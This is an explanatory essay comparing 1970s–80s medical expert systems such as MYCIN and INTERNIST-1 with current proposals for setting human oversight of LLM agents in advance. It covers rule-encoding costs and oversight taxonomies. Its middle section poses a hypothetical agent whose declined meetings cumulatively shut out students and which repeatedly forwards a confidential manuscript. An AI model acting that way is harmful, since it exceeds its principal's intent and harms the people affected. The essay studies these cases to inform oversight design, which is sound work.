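# Encoding human judgment before deployment: what medical expert systems suggest about oversight of AI agents

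## Expert systems and the proposal to set human oversight in advance

An expert system is a computer program that solves problems in a narrow field by applying knowledge from human experts, usually in the form of if-then rules. Expert systems first appeared in the 1960s and drew heavy investment in the 1980s, and several of the best known were medical. A specialist explained how to recognise a disease or choose a drug, a programmer turned the explanation into rules, and the program applied them to patients the specialist never met. By the end of the 1980s, enthusiasm had faded. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, blames the cost of building and maintaining the systems, their inability to learn, and their brittleness, meaning that their results became unreliable at and beyond the limits of what the rules covered.

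Researchers now propose something similar for LLM agents. An LLM agent uses a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text) to plan and act through software tools over many steps, such as reading mail, drafting replies and booking meetings. A person who checks every step loses most of the time the agent is meant to save. Under the proposal, experts would do much of the supervising beforehand by writing the rules, limits and tests under which the agent will work. This raises again the old question of whether experts can write down their judgment in advance or a person must exercise it case by case.

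The comparison between medical expert systems and AI agents has a limit. Senator describes large language models as another way to capture knowledge, drawn from internet text and stored in numerical weights that people can hardly examine. An agent therefore starts with a good deal of knowledge about medicine, law or office routine. Experts mostly add instructions about what the agent may do, how sure it must be, and when it must stop. Developers of a medical expert system had to write down all of that and the medical knowledge too.

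### How MYCIN reasoned

Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and, later, meningitis. A physician with a very sick patient often has to choose an antibiotic before the laboratory identifies the organism. MYCIN was designed to name the likely organisms and recommend a drug. In a small test on meningitis, its prescriptions compared well with those of specialists.

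The program's two main parts were a knowledge base of medical facts and rules and a separate interpreter that reasoned with them, so a programmer could change the medical knowledge without rewriting the interpreter. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, counted 200 rules in 1975; by 1978 there were almost 500. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* prints one rule in full. If the organism is gram-negative (the result of a dye test that divides bacteria into two large groups), is rod-shaped, and grows without oxygen, then there is "suggestive evidence (.6)" that it is bacteroides, a common gut bacterium. Among the treatment rules, one excluded five drugs, including vancomycin, when the patient had meningitis. Another ranked five drugs for use against bacteroides, from clindamycin and chloramphenicol at 0.99 to carbenicillin at 0.27.

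The interpreter used backward chaining, working from a goal back to the evidence. To find out which organisms needed treatment, it collected every rule whose conclusion bore on that goal and tested each rule's conditions. If the truth of a condition was unknown, that condition became a new goal with its own set of rules. When the rules could not settle a condition, the program prompted the physician for an answer, and if the physician had none, the interpreter skipped the rule.

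Van Melle shows one such chain. The program asks whether the laboratory added penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin, to a blood culture. The answer helps determine whether the organism is a contaminant from outside the sample. A contaminant causes no disease, and the program lists an organism for treatment only if it causes significant disease. By typing WHY, a physician could follow this chain upward one link at a time and read the rule behind each link. In another consultation, about a 55-year-old man with a gram-negative rod in his blood, the program asked about fifty questions, then identified four possible organisms and selected one drug that covers all of them, gentamicin, with a dose based on body weight.

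MYCIN only gave advice. The treating physician read it and decided what to prescribe, so no specialist had to take part in the decision, but a physician still made it. When an AI agent sends a message or changes a record, nobody reads its conclusion before it acts, unless someone has added that step.

### Certainty factors

Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, the physicians who supplied the first rules, seldom spoke with certainty. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by members of the project, they would tell the programmers that a finding "suggests" a conclusion or lends it credence. The group therefore gave each rule and fact a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

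A 1974 transcript in *Knowledge Engineering*, another of the project's chapters, shows how such a number got into the program. The user starts a new rule and enters four conditions in near-English: the organism is a gram-negative rod, it is anaerobic (it grows without oxygen), it came from the blood, and the user thinks it entered the body through the gastrointestinal tract. The user then enters the conclusion, that the organism is probably a bacteroides. The program prompts for the certainty on a scale of 1 to 10, and the user types 9. The program prints the rule back, with the stain and the shape as separate conditions and the 9 as "strongly suggestive evidence (.9)", and adds it after the user types YES. The transcript doesn't record why the user chose 9 rather than 8, or which patients the user had in mind.

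The certainty of a conclusion was the rule's own certainty factor multiplied by the certainty of its weakest condition. If a physician was 0.6 sure that the organism had come from the gut, and sure of everything else, the certainty of RULE200's conclusion was 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. A condition with a certainty of 0.2 or less counted as unknown, and the rule did not fire.

Several rules often supported the same conclusion. For two positive factors X and Y, the program computed X + Y × (1 − X), so the second piece of evidence moved the total part of the remaining way to 1. With 0.6 and 0.4 the result is 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76, and the order makes no difference. At first the program combined the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. This gave too much weight to contrary evidence. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring a hypothesis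 to 0.999, and a single contrary rule at 0.8 then cut it to 0.199, just under the threshold, so the program dropped it. Around 1977 van Melle changed the formula for factors of opposite sign to (X + Y) / (1 − min(|X|, |Y|)), which leaves the same hypothesis at about 0.99.

The arithmetic treats every rule as independent evidence. RULE200 and the three-condition rule for bacteroides both use the stain, the shape and the oxygen requirement, so if both fired for one patient, the formula would count those findings twice and give 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.96. Weak evidence also adds up quickly, with ten rules at 0.2 each bringing a conclusion to 0.89. The project's members knew this and judged that it did no serious harm in their own field. David Heckerman, in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, proved that the original definition of the factors contradicts the formulas for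 combining them. Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, later recommended belief networks, which rest on ordinary probability theory, to avoid many of the difficulties.

MYCIN worked well despite this, and one experiment suggests why. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports that in 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every rule's factor to a coarser scale. With five steps between 0 and 1, the recommended therapy stayed the same in all ten cases, but with only two steps it changed in three. One antibiotic covers many organisms, so a somewhat wrong list of suspects can still lead to the right prescription. In a field where each conclusion calls for its own action, a wrong conclusion would lead to the wrong action.

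### The bottleneck

The complaint that knowledge is hard to get into a program goes back to DENDRAL, a Stanford program that preceded MYCIN and worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometry data. Later writers usually attribute the idea of a knowledge acquisition bottleneck to Edward Feigenbaum, one of DENDRAL's leaders, and *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* also credits him with the term "knowledge engineering". *Knowledge Engineering* recounts that in the first version of DENDRAL, the fact that carbon has an atomic weight of 12 was written into a function in the program's code. Someone had to rewrite the function whenever a test case brought in a new element or isotope. The chapter credits a 1970 DENDRAL paper with the observation that putting knowledge of a field into a program "was a bottleneck" in building such systems.

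Any chemist can state the atomic weight of carbon, but putting such facts into a program was hard. The DENDRAL group removed much of that difficulty by storing facts separately from code. MYCIN did the same, but its builders found that this helped less than they had hoped. Once rules were easy to edit, getting their content right became the hard part. Feigenbaum's general claim is about this later difficulty. He argued that the slow, costly work of getting expertise out of people and into usable form limits an expert system more than its method of reasoning does.

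Building an expert system requires a knowledge engineer, who questions an expert and turns the answers into a form the program can use. The questioning is called elicitation. Knowledge engineers know far less about the field than the expert does, and the language experts use with novices is often too imprecise for a program that has to perform at a high level.

### Where the human stands

Terms for human involvement in AI are used somewhat inconsistently. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose sorting them by cause and effect. A person is *in the loop* if the system cannot produce a decision without their contribution. Baum and Laux call this a gate, and it remains one even when approval has become a routine signature. A person is *on the loop* if the system produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them, like a switch. The two may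 look almost alike on a screen. For example, a clerk is a gate if an order goes out only after they press a button, and a switch if they have a minute to press a button that cancels it. Both are forms of runtime oversight, in which people approve, monitor or correct a system's actions while it works.

People can also act *in advance*, by setting constraints, permissions or parameters before the system operates. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory oversight. They classify it as "on the loop" because the system runs without the person, but they stress that it is a different kind of control. Someone acting in advance can only change the range of actions open to the system, whereas someone watching it can stop a particular action.

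Their example is a self-driving car. If the car asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, the driver is in the loop for lane changes. If it picks its own route and the driver may overrule it, the driver is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to approve or overrule, but a driver who can adjust how sensitive the brakes are exercises control in advance. The same driver holds all three positions on one trip. With MYCIN, two different people exercised oversight. The specialist contributed judgment beforehand, and the treating physician decided whether to act on the system's advice.

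Every design choice constrains what a machine will later do, so the term "anticipatory oversight" could end up describing ordinary engineering. Baum and Laux separate the two with three conditions. Oversight must concern a system already in operation, it must address a particular setting of use, and the person overseeing the system must be able to inspect how it behaves and revise the constraints. They regard the ability to revise as the most important of these, and a choice that nobody can revisit counts as design rather than oversight.

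### The case for deciding beforehand

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest argument for this kind of oversight. Two of the four researchers who wrote it also wrote that taxonomy. The paper starts from a dilemma. Reviewing each of an agent's actions removes the autonomy people use agents for, while reviewing its behaviour in bulk comes too late to prevent harms that develop only over many actions.

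They imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of her messages an hour. Each time the agent declines a meeting, the refusal is reasonable on its own, because the slot is taken or the topic is marginal. But over a week, most of the refusals go to students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She would reject that pattern if she saw it, but no single refusal reveals it. Similarly, the agent might forward an unpublished manuscript half a dozen times, with a sensible reason each time, until the confidential work has circulated widely.

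The remedy draws on older work by Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied how people supervise machines. He divided the supervisor's job into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. Monitoring is the part people do worst over long periods, and it also limits an agent's autonomy the most. Baum and colleagues therefore have the supervisor concentrate on planning and teaching beforehand and on learning afterwards. Managers have long delegated to human subordinates in this way. But a human assistant picks up the employer's priorities through training, conversation and life in the organisation. Nobody can count on an agent to do the same, so someone has to state those priorities explicitly.

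The *normative agenda* is the document that does this. It states the purposes of the delegation and the limits on what the agent may do, including which tools and data it may use and which people it may deal with. It lists the values and commitments, called considerations, that should guide the agent where the rules don't settle what to do. It sets escalation triggers, the conditions under which the agent must hand a case to a human, such as high stakes, an unfamiliar situation or too much uncertainty. Training, software restrictions or outside monitors must also make the agent follow the agenda, which the paper concedes is otherwise only a statement of intent.

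Baum and colleagues do not expect the agenda to be complete, because they hold that practical reasons work as defaults with exceptions that no one can list in full. The research leader may let her agent turn down unsolicited media requests. That permission does not apply when the journalist turns out to be an old collaborator, and no fuller wording of the default would have covered every such case. After the agent has worked for a while, the person therefore reviews what it did, finds commitments she held but had not written down, and amends the agenda for the next round. A round can last anywhere from one session to months.

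The agenda also keeps runtime oversight, with escalation triggers that call in a human on terms it sets. Engineers have arrived at a similar mix. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) combines checkpoints required by the written specification with reviews that the coordinating software requests when it detects unusual behaviour or mounting cost. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) emphasises human judgment as a structural requirement of autonomous systems and matches oversight to five tiers of task.

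The dilemma is convincing for an agent that takes dozens of small actions an hour, but weaker where actions are few enough, and important enough, for a person to approve each one. The example of the students also counts partly against the argument. The research leader discovers that she puts students first only after reviewing a week of refusals, and by then the students have gone without supervision. Here, judgment set in advance still depends on a person who later reacts to actual cases, and that person needs time. Baum and colleagues admit that an unsupported person will fail at the task, and that agendas and inspection records can become mere show. Their account is philosophical and reports no trial. It sets three requirements: the agenda must preserve reasons rather than reduce them to a closed list of rules, people must be able to read the agent's conduct against it, and revisions must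 reach the agent reliably and soon. Baum and colleagues doubt that present agents meet these requirements, and conclude that operators should postpone using high-risk systems that fall short.

The practice has no agreed name yet. Baum and colleagues note that other researchers speak of a human *over* the loop, and *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) adds another variant. "Calibration-time oversight", or front-loaded oversight, means that people set rules, tests, thresholds, escalation conditions and rubrics (written lists of criteria for scoring an output) before the system acts. But "calibration" has other uses. In statistics, a forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. In *TAG* (2026), calibrating means adjusting a language model that judges other models' work until it rejects what a human expert would reject. *Agent Calibration under Deployment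 Change* (2026) comes closer to oversight in advance, because an expert supplies a "method contract" that lists a task's steps, required evidence, permissible alternatives and checkpoints.

### Four things that people encode

A method contract, a rubric and a normative agenda may each contain statements of very different sorts. MYCIN's knowledge base already did.

| What people encode | In MYCIN | In an agent that handles mail |
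|---|---|---|
| Domain facts | Blood is normally sterile | Which correspondents are students |
| Decision rules | Against bacteroides, choose from five ranked drugs | Decline unsolicited media requests |
| Acceptable error rates | Treat certainty of 0.2 or less as no knowledge | How unsure the agent may be before it hands a message over |
| Values | Give extra weight to an organism that often kills | Supervising students matters more than a tidy calendar |

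Each sort goes wrong in a different way. An observation can correct a domain fact. Checking a decision rule takes a set of cases and a standard for a good outcome, or at least other experts to compare the rule with. An acceptable error rate depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Once somebody has decided that, data can show whether the system keeps to the rate. Data can't settle whether a value is right, but the people it affects can dispute it.

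People often encode one sort of judgment while thinking about another. MYCIN's builders introduced the 0.2 threshold to keep the program from pursuing weak leads and asking pointless questions, but they also decided how much evidence a conclusion needs, which is a medical judgment. A language model that learns to copy an expert's rejections, as in *TAG*, also implicitly adopts the expert's tolerance for error.

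The certainty factors are the clearest case. Some came from published statistics, such as those relating the cause of meningitis to the patient's age. Most, according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, mixed probability with costs and benefits, and critics objected that the value judgments were "buried" in the number. One rule suggested treatment for *Pseudomonas* in patients with burns and left out other organisms that also infect burns. *Pseudomonas* is aggressive, often fatal and resistant to most common antibiotics, so the rule gave it more weight than its frequency alone would justify. If a new drug made the infection easy to cure, the part of the factor that reflected danger should shrink, and the part that reflected frequency should stay the same. But a physician updating the knowledge base would find a single number, with no indication of how much of it reflected danger.

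## What project records show about the cost of turning expert judgment into rules

Entering a rule into MYCIN took one short exchange at a terminal, but working out what the rule should contain, and how it behaved alongside several hundred others, took years. The people who built medical expert systems recorded this labour in project histories and technical chapters, with figures ranging from one hour per rule to about eighty. Part of that gap reflects the difficulty of the subject, but much of it comes from differences in what each project counted as work on the rules.

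### Refining MYCIN's rules

MYCIN's builders, in *Major Lessons from This Work*, the final chapter of their book on the project, divide knowledge engineering into three stages. The expert and the knowledge engineer first agree on the problem and on the terms in which the program will describe it. They then write rules in those terms, and afterwards refine the rules in response to the program's early performance. Once MYCIN had a satisfactory set of terms, experts and knowledge engineers mostly worked together through a cycle of six steps, which *Knowledge Engineering* lists:

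1. The expert tells the knowledge engineer which rules to add or change.
2. The knowledge engineer changes the knowledge base.
3. The knowledge engineer runs one or more old cases to check for consistency.
4. If an old case goes wrong, the knowledge engineer discusses it with the expert, and they return to step 1.
5. The expert runs the changed system on new cases until a problem appears.
6. If a substantial number of cases produce no problem, they stop. Otherwise they return to step 1.

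Old cases matter because a rule that improves the advice for one patient can worsen it for another. The builders kept an indexed library of test cases, ran many of them overnight, and had the computer record every difference that a set of changes made to the advice. The knowledge engineer then had to decide which differences were harmful. The stopping rule is loose because it doesn't quantify "substantial".

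The group considered the slowness of this cycle one of the main problems in building an expert system. But in the early years, much of the time went to work that the rules depended on but that did not directly produce any. Experts kept bringing up kinds of knowledge that the program could not yet handle, and programmers had to change its code before it would run efficiently with them, or sometimes run at all. The group also spent considerable time learning how the experts thought about infectious disease in general, and some time rethinking the program's whole approach to a problem.

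MYCIN's builders had assumed that rules were independent enough for an expert to write a new one without looking at the rest, which would save experts trouble. In practice, some experts wanted to see similar rules first, largely because they found it hard to choose a certainty factor in isolation. For example, if one existing rule supports a conclusion at 0.2 and another supports it at 0.8, an expert who thinks a new piece of evidence is about as strong as the evidence behind the 0.8 can enter 0.8 for it too. Members of the group argued over whether to set factors by comparison or to judge each rule by itself.

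They had also assumed that an expert could ignore how the program chained rules together and combined their factors. But an expert sometimes needed to know how a rule would affect the whole solution, partly because of the 0.2 threshold. Two rules that each support *Streptococcus* at 0.1 combine to 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19, so on that evidence alone the program leaves it off the list of suspects. A third rule at 0.1 would raise the total to 0.27 and put it on the list. Somebody who added that rule without knowing about the other two, or about the threshold, could unintentionally change a patient's treatment. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, people writing rules sometimes chose factors with the threshold in mind.

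### Attempts to do without the knowledge engineer

Randall Davis, a member of the MYCIN group, wrote a program called TEIRESIAS to let specialists correct rules themselves. The specialist ran a case and, when the advice looked wrong, found the faulty rule and fixed it immediately. TEIRESIAS had analysed the existing rules to model what rules on each subject usually contained. It used these models to suggest what a correction might lack and to point out incomplete areas of the knowledge base.

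The infectious disease specialists who worked with the group never used the whole of TEIRESIAS routinely. The builders still judged the experiment highly successful because it showed that a specific case focuses an expert's attention and that a program can use a model of its own rules. Much of the code later went into other tools. But these results don't show that TEIRESIAS saved specialists time, and their failure to adopt it suggests that it didn't save them enough.

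The group concluded more broadly that its attempts to depend less on knowledge engineers had been "largely unsuccessful". Experts with little training could probably manage with such tools in very simple fields. More complex fields required more of the experts' time, but experts in those fields seemed to have less time available. The only solution the group found was to have a knowledge engineer keep translating.

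Using several experts added another difficulty. The group had no tool for reaching agreement when experts thought in different concepts, rather than using different words for the same concept. Its best remedy was to appoint a knowledge base "czar", one person responsible for keeping the rules coherent. This made the rules consistent, but it also meant that one person settled questions on which the specialists disagreed.

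Some funding agencies seemed to believe that copying sentences from textbooks into rules would produce clinical expertise. The group considered having a program read simplified versions of journal articles, but decided that simplifying an article would take as much thought as writing the rules directly.

### INTERNIST-1 and QMR

A group at the University of Pittsburgh had people read the medical literature to build the knowledge base for INTERNIST-1, a program for diagnosis across all of internal medicine. Quick Medical Reference (QMR), its successor for personal computers, kept the same knowledge base. Miller (2010), who joined the group as a medical student in 1973, recounts the project's history in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*.

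The project's medical authority was Jack Myers, a former chairman of medicine with a photographic memory and a national reputation for solving difficult cases. Most expert systems of the time were built by having a knowledge engineer question an expert like him. Myers instead made published studies the standard. A finding could enter a disease's profile only if two separate groups had reported it from patients they had seen themselves.

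A contributor, often a volunteer medical student or resident, picked a disease that the knowledge base lacked and began with textbooks. The contributor then read 50 to 250 journal articles, listed the findings that met the standard, and consulted clinical experts about gaps and contradictions. Reviewing the literature typically took two to four weeks of full-time work. Profiles averaged 85 findings and included links to eight or ten related diseases. Myers then led a seminar in which the project's clinicians compared the draft with profiles of similar diseases, reconciled conflicting numbers, and identified points that needed more reading.

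Each finding had two numbers. Its frequency, from 1 to 5, measured how many patients with the disease have the finding, and contributors took this from the published cases. Its evoking strength, from 0 to 5, measured how strongly the finding points to the disease. In the profile of alcoholic hepatitis, fever has a frequency of 4 because a large majority of patients have it, and an evoking strength of 0 because so many other illnesses cause it. Mallory bodies, an abnormality visible in a liver biopsy, score 3 on both.

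Myers and other senior clinicians supplied most of the evoking strengths, so part of this literature-based knowledge base was still personal judgment. Contributors found these numbers easier to assign once about half the knowledge base was built, because they could look up the values other diseases had for the same finding. MYCIN's experts had wanted similar help.

Builders of diagnostic systems for industry also had trouble with such numbers. Eshelman and McDermott, in *MOLE*, describe an earlier tool called MORE, which required experts to put a numerical weight on each link between a symptom and a possible cause. Experts often chose the weights ad hoc, and this became the weakest part of the process. Its successor, MOLE, only required experts to name the events and indicate which were associated. The program then assigned the weights, assuming that every symptom has a cause and that one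 cause is usually enough to explain it. Eshelman and McDermott illustrate this with faults in a steel rolling mill. The assumption of a single cause is riskier in internal medicine, where a patient may well have several diseases.

The reading for one disease in INTERNIST-1 took 80 to 160 hours, assuming a 40-hour week, or roughly one to two hours per finding. This excludes the seminar and the experts' time. Miller estimates that building and maintaining the knowledge base had taken about 50 person-years by the time of writing.

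In the mid-1980s Harry Pople, the project's computer scientist, was designing a new diagnostic method that would consider how severe an illness was and how it developed, but it needed much more detailed profiles. Myers remarked that the existing knowledge base had already taken a "person-decade" of effort, and that there was no "person-century" left in his lifetime for the new one. He and Miller kept the old profiles and built QMR around them. The effort of encoding therefore limited which reasoning methods the project could use, since a method that needed different knowledge would have meant redoing much of the work.

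The Pittsburgh group also tested whether different people would produce the same profile, which few builders of expert systems tried. In the early 1990s, Nunzia Giuse and colleagues gave clinical experts at seven sites the same 109 articles on perinephric abscess (a collection of pus around the kidney), along with instructions and a program for entering findings. The profiles were very similar, and Miller concludes that people with adequate clinical expertise and standard methods can be expected to agree. The result is encouraging, but the study covered only one disease, and experts who had to choose their own articles might have agreed less.

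### Small systems built with EMYCIN

Some systems took far less work to build. EMYCIN was MYCIN's interpreter without the medical rules, so a builder could add rules on another subject and have a working consultation program. Stanford researchers and their collaborators used it to build PUFF, which interprets lung function tests; CLOT, which diagnoses bleeding disorders; and SACON, which advises engineers. *Experience Using EMYCIN*, by Bennett and Engelmore, reports how long SACON and CLOT took to build.

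SACON helped engineers use MARC, a large program that simulates how structures such as aircraft wings behave under load. An engineer needed about a year of experience to use all of MARC's options well. With SACON, the engineer answered questions about the structure and its loads, and the system then recommended a type of analysis. Under one of its rules, metal fatigue is certain to occur if the material is a metal, the engineer can tolerate an error of 5 to 30 percent, the stress exceeds 0.9 on a standardised scale, and the load will repeat between 1,000 and 10,000 times.

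SACON's expert spent about two months describing the task and formulating the knowledge base, and implementing and testing the rules took about two more months. Bennett and Engelmore estimate that the first 170 rules took an average of four hours each, and that any further rule would take about two. The work went fastest when the knowledge engineer imitated EMYCIN, chaining backward from a goal and asking the expert for each rule when it was needed. This produced many of the rules and taught the expert how the program would use them, which MYCIN's builders had hoped experts would not need to know.

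CLOT took three days to build. The builders spent the first day discussing medical concepts and diagnostic strategy, and the other two working out details and entering them. They spent about 60 person-hours on 60 rules, or about one hour per rule. EMYCIN had improved since SACON and now checked each new rule against existing rules on the same subject. It reported pairs of rules that had identical conditions but conflicting conclusions, and pairs in which one rule's conditions included all of the other's.

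Both systems took little effort to build, partly because EMYCIN already included the interpreter, the explanation facility and the editing tools. Their tasks also suited EMYCIN, which works best when the answer comes from a fixed list, the data describe a single moment, and a limited vocabulary covers the problem. SACON chose among 36 types of analysis and CLOT among 13 diagnoses. PUFF was simpler in one respect, because its rules described only one kind of object, whereas MYCIN had to track a patient, several cultures and the organisms in each. SACON's rules used deliberately cautious estimates of stress, so they could give definite conclusions without certainty factors.

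CLOT also took little time to build because its builders stopped early. Its expert was a third-year medical student, and no specialist had refined the rules when Bennett and Engelmore described them. They expected the "arduous task" of reaching expert performance to go faster with a structure in place, but had not yet been able to test this. CLOT had been through the first draft in MYCIN's cycle but little of the refinement, so its figure of one hour per rule applies only to a prototype.

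SACON's estimate also leaves out meetings, the initial formulation of the problem, demonstrations and report writing. Yet Bennett and Engelmore believe that the success of the later work depends largely on first deciding what advice the system will give and through what chain of reasoning. Without that structure, they write, an expert typically produces "a confused and unusable web of facts".

### Cancer protocols and OPAL

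ONCOCIN, another Stanford system, advised physicians treating cancer patients under research protocols. A protocol is a written plan that specifies the drugs and how to adjust them as the patient responds. Although oncologists had already written these plans down, they were hard to encode because a protocol unfolds over many visits and the order of its steps matters. EMYCIN had been a poor fit for problems of this kind, so ONCOCIN's builders gave it up and lost the advantage that had made CLOT so quick to build.

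*An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management* describes the project as having two parallel purposes, basic scientific research and building a tool for a particular group of physicians. The time spent on its first protocols therefore also produced new methods of representing treatment plans.

Mark Musen and colleagues later built OPAL, a program that let oncologists describe a new protocol by filling in forms on a screen. According to the grant abstract on Grantome, a database of research funding, OPAL was meant to let oncologists enter protocols without help from computer scientists. Another part of the system let them review a protocol graphically. The builders later added diagrams with boxes and arrows showing the order of treatments and the main decision points.

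OPAL divided the work differently from TEIRESIAS. Knowledge engineers still had to build a general model of what a cancer protocol consists of, but after that, adding a protocol mostly meant filling in the model with particular drugs, doses and conditions. The group entered thirty-five protocols this way, for cancers of many different organs. It kept looking for ways to let clinicians enter more of each protocol themselves, so OPAL had reduced the need for computing specialists but not eliminated it.

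This method is worthwhile when a field has many items of the same form. A hospital that runs dozens of cancer protocols can spread the work of building the model across all of them. MYCIN's rules for blood infections had no such template, so the group could not fill in the same form again when it moved on to meningitis. Thirty-five protocols is a measure of output, and without the oncologists' hours we can't calculate the labour per protocol to compare with the figures for SACON and CLOT.

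### Comparing the figures

The table is based on a 40-hour working week, a 160-hour month and a 2,000-hour year. MYCIN's total comes from *Enhancing Academic Advisement with Case-Based Reasoning* (2026), a paper about student advising that discusses MYCIN as background.

| System | Output | Recorded effort | Hours per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | About 500 rules | About 20 person-years | About 80 per rule |
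| SACON | 170 rules | Two months from the expert, and about two more to implement and test the rules | About 4 per rule, including 1.9 from the expert |
| CLOT | 60 rules | 60 person-hours over three days | 1 per rule |
| INTERNIST-1 and QMR | A disease profile with 85 findings | Two to four weeks of reading | 80 to 160 per disease, or 1 to 2 per finding |

MYCIN's 80 hours and CLOT's one hour measure different things. The figure of twenty person-years is second-hand, but its size is plausible. MYCIN's builders reported that it and related programs led to six doctoral dissertations, and that people not working for degrees put in at least as much effort again. A total that large must include the interpreter, the explanation system and much research, most of which CLOT's builders inherited. The time needed to add a rule to an existing system is much closer to CLOT's figure, while the time needed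 to open up a new field is closer to MYCIN's.

*What Should an LLM Know?* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) gives another figure, reporting that knowledge engineers in the 1980s expected 5 to 10 rules per expert per day. It cites a 1992 conference paper on raising pigs, of which Menzies was the first author. That project added an expert system to AUSPIG, an Australian program that models pig growth. *Combining heuristics and simulation models* (Black, Fleming and colleagues, 1990) reports that the project's first three months produced a prototype that outperformed the human experts. A reader's review of the 1992 paper, *An Expert System for Raising Pigs* (2002), covers the system's methods, its effect on profits and its maintenance, but mentions no daily rate. Because the 1992 paper reports on a single system, it is weak evidence for what knowledge engineers expected across a decade.

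The rate is still about right for first drafts. SACON's expert produced about four rules per working day, and CLOT's medical student produced about twenty. An INTERNIST-1 contributor who spent two to four weeks recording 85 findings averaged between four and nine a day.

Finished knowledge bases grew much more slowly than experts could draft rules. MYCIN gained only about 100 rules a year between 1975 and 1978, which one expert drafting 5 to 10 a day could produce in two to four weeks. Growth was even slower in a recent industrial project. According to *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a set of rules for detecting faults in building equipment grew from 18 to 118 over seven years and 11 major updates, an average gain of about 14 a year, with ten experts contributing. One engineer developed the rules, an administrator coded them, and a committee of two to eight people met biweekly to refine the logic.

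The people on these projects presumably had other duties, and counting only the surviving rules leaves out those they wrote and later replaced. The slow growth still suggests that drafting rules is a small part of the job, and that most of the work is agreeing on them, testing them together and changing them afterwards. Multiplying the number of rules by the time it takes to write one will therefore give an estimate that is far too low.

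All these numbers come from people describing their own projects, or from later writers repeating their figures. Bennett and Engelmore warn that their numbers are simple averages from initial construction, and that tasks varied widely. Miller wrote almost four decades after the Pittsburgh project began. Builders had little reason to keep separate records of research and encoding when the same people did both on the same day.

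The published record probably makes the work look more successful than it was. Teams that gave up before they had a working system had no results to publish, so their hours are missing from the averages. The failures on record are mostly setbacks in projects that continued. The Pittsburgh group, for instance, spent a year on a program that reasoned from the causes of disease, dropped it because the running time grew exponentially with the number of findings, and then built INTERNIST-1.

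### Correcting a draft instead of starting from nothing

The quickest results came where someone had organised the knowledge before the programmers arrived. Doyle's *Expert Systems Without Computers* (1984) describes a 1980 workshop where several teams of knowledge engineers worked with two experts who had thoroughly documented their own expertise. Each team had a working prototype within a couple of days. Doyle argued that many more experts could do this if sufficiently motivated, and that they could rough out a knowledge base with a human apprentice before using a computer. Two volunteers at a workshop are weak evidence for that, since most experts had never written such an account, but the example suggests that programming was the easier part of the work.

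If experts won't write the first draft, someone else can write it for them. *Intanify AI Platform* (2025), a company's account of its software for auditing intellectual property, describes how the company's knowledge engineers reduced the time they needed with each expert. They cut it to three days by testing rules against cases from the start, instead of waiting until the rules were nearly complete. They cut it to two days by having a knowledge engineer and an in-house expert prepare a draft from the literature and send it to the outside expert beforehand. Experts often changed these drafts significantly. The team finished in a day with one exceptionally quick expert, but the company says this will rarely be possible with current technology. These figures cover only the outside expert's sessions, not the time spent preparing the draft.

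A language model can now write the first draft of the rules at almost no cost. Srinivasan and Menzies had a model list rules for configuring software, such as which settings make a database faster, and asked human specialists to correct the list. Each specialist took part in 6 to 10 short email exchanges over 5 to 17 days. The longest reply was 19 lines, and most follow-ups were one to three lines. The experiment covered eight tasks and produced nine sets of corrections, because two specialists worked separately on one task.

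The specialists changed the model's rules in five of the nine sets, rejected a rule about the PostgreSQL database, and marked rules as uncertain in three sets. Each task ended up with two to eight rules. The model then used these rules to propose settings, and a search program continued from those settings, with a limit of 24 trials in all. With the corrected rules, this method reached the top statistical rank on seven of the eight tasks.

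That is a small fraction of the effort that SACON took, though the jobs differ greatly in size. SACON needed 170 rules to cover its whole subject. Here, a handful of rules only had to give a search a good starting point, and the search could recover from a poor one. Two specialists who worked on the same task approved different sets of rules, and the search reached the same typical result with both. A simple search program that used no language model and no expert also reached the top rank on seven of the eight tasks. The specialists corrected the model's rules quickly, but on most of these tasks the search would have done about as well without their help.

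## What fieldwork and theory say about judgment that experts could not state

Refining rules took much longer than drafting them, but the effort figures don't explain why experts found it so hard to say what the rules should contain. MYCIN's builders knew that physicians knew more than the program did. William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, recalls in *The Conceptual Nature of Knowledge, Situations, and Activity* (1997) that they assumed this extra knowledge consisted of more rules, which they could add with more work. He came to think that the rules left out the reasons and strategy behind them. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe blamed what engineers were willing to count as knowledge. Some philosophers went further and held that no set of rules can contain everything an expert knows.

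### The tetracycline rule

Clancey set out to build GUIDON, a program that would use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. The rules were hard to teach from, even though they came from specialists in the field the students were training in. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey (1983) attributes the difficulty to what the rules left out. MYCIN could show a student how one rule led to another, but it had no information about why any rule was correct.

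His main example is a rule about an antibiotic: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The drug collects in a child's developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Physicians consider that an undesirable change to the body, so they avoid the drug. The rule gives the age limit and the prohibition but leaves out the reasoning that connects them.

Suppose a seven-year-old has an infection that could be fatal, and tetracycline is the best available treatment. A physician who knows the reason for the rule can weigh stained teeth against the child's life and prescribe the drug. Someone who has only the rule can't do this, because the rule doesn't include what harm the drug causes or how serious it is.

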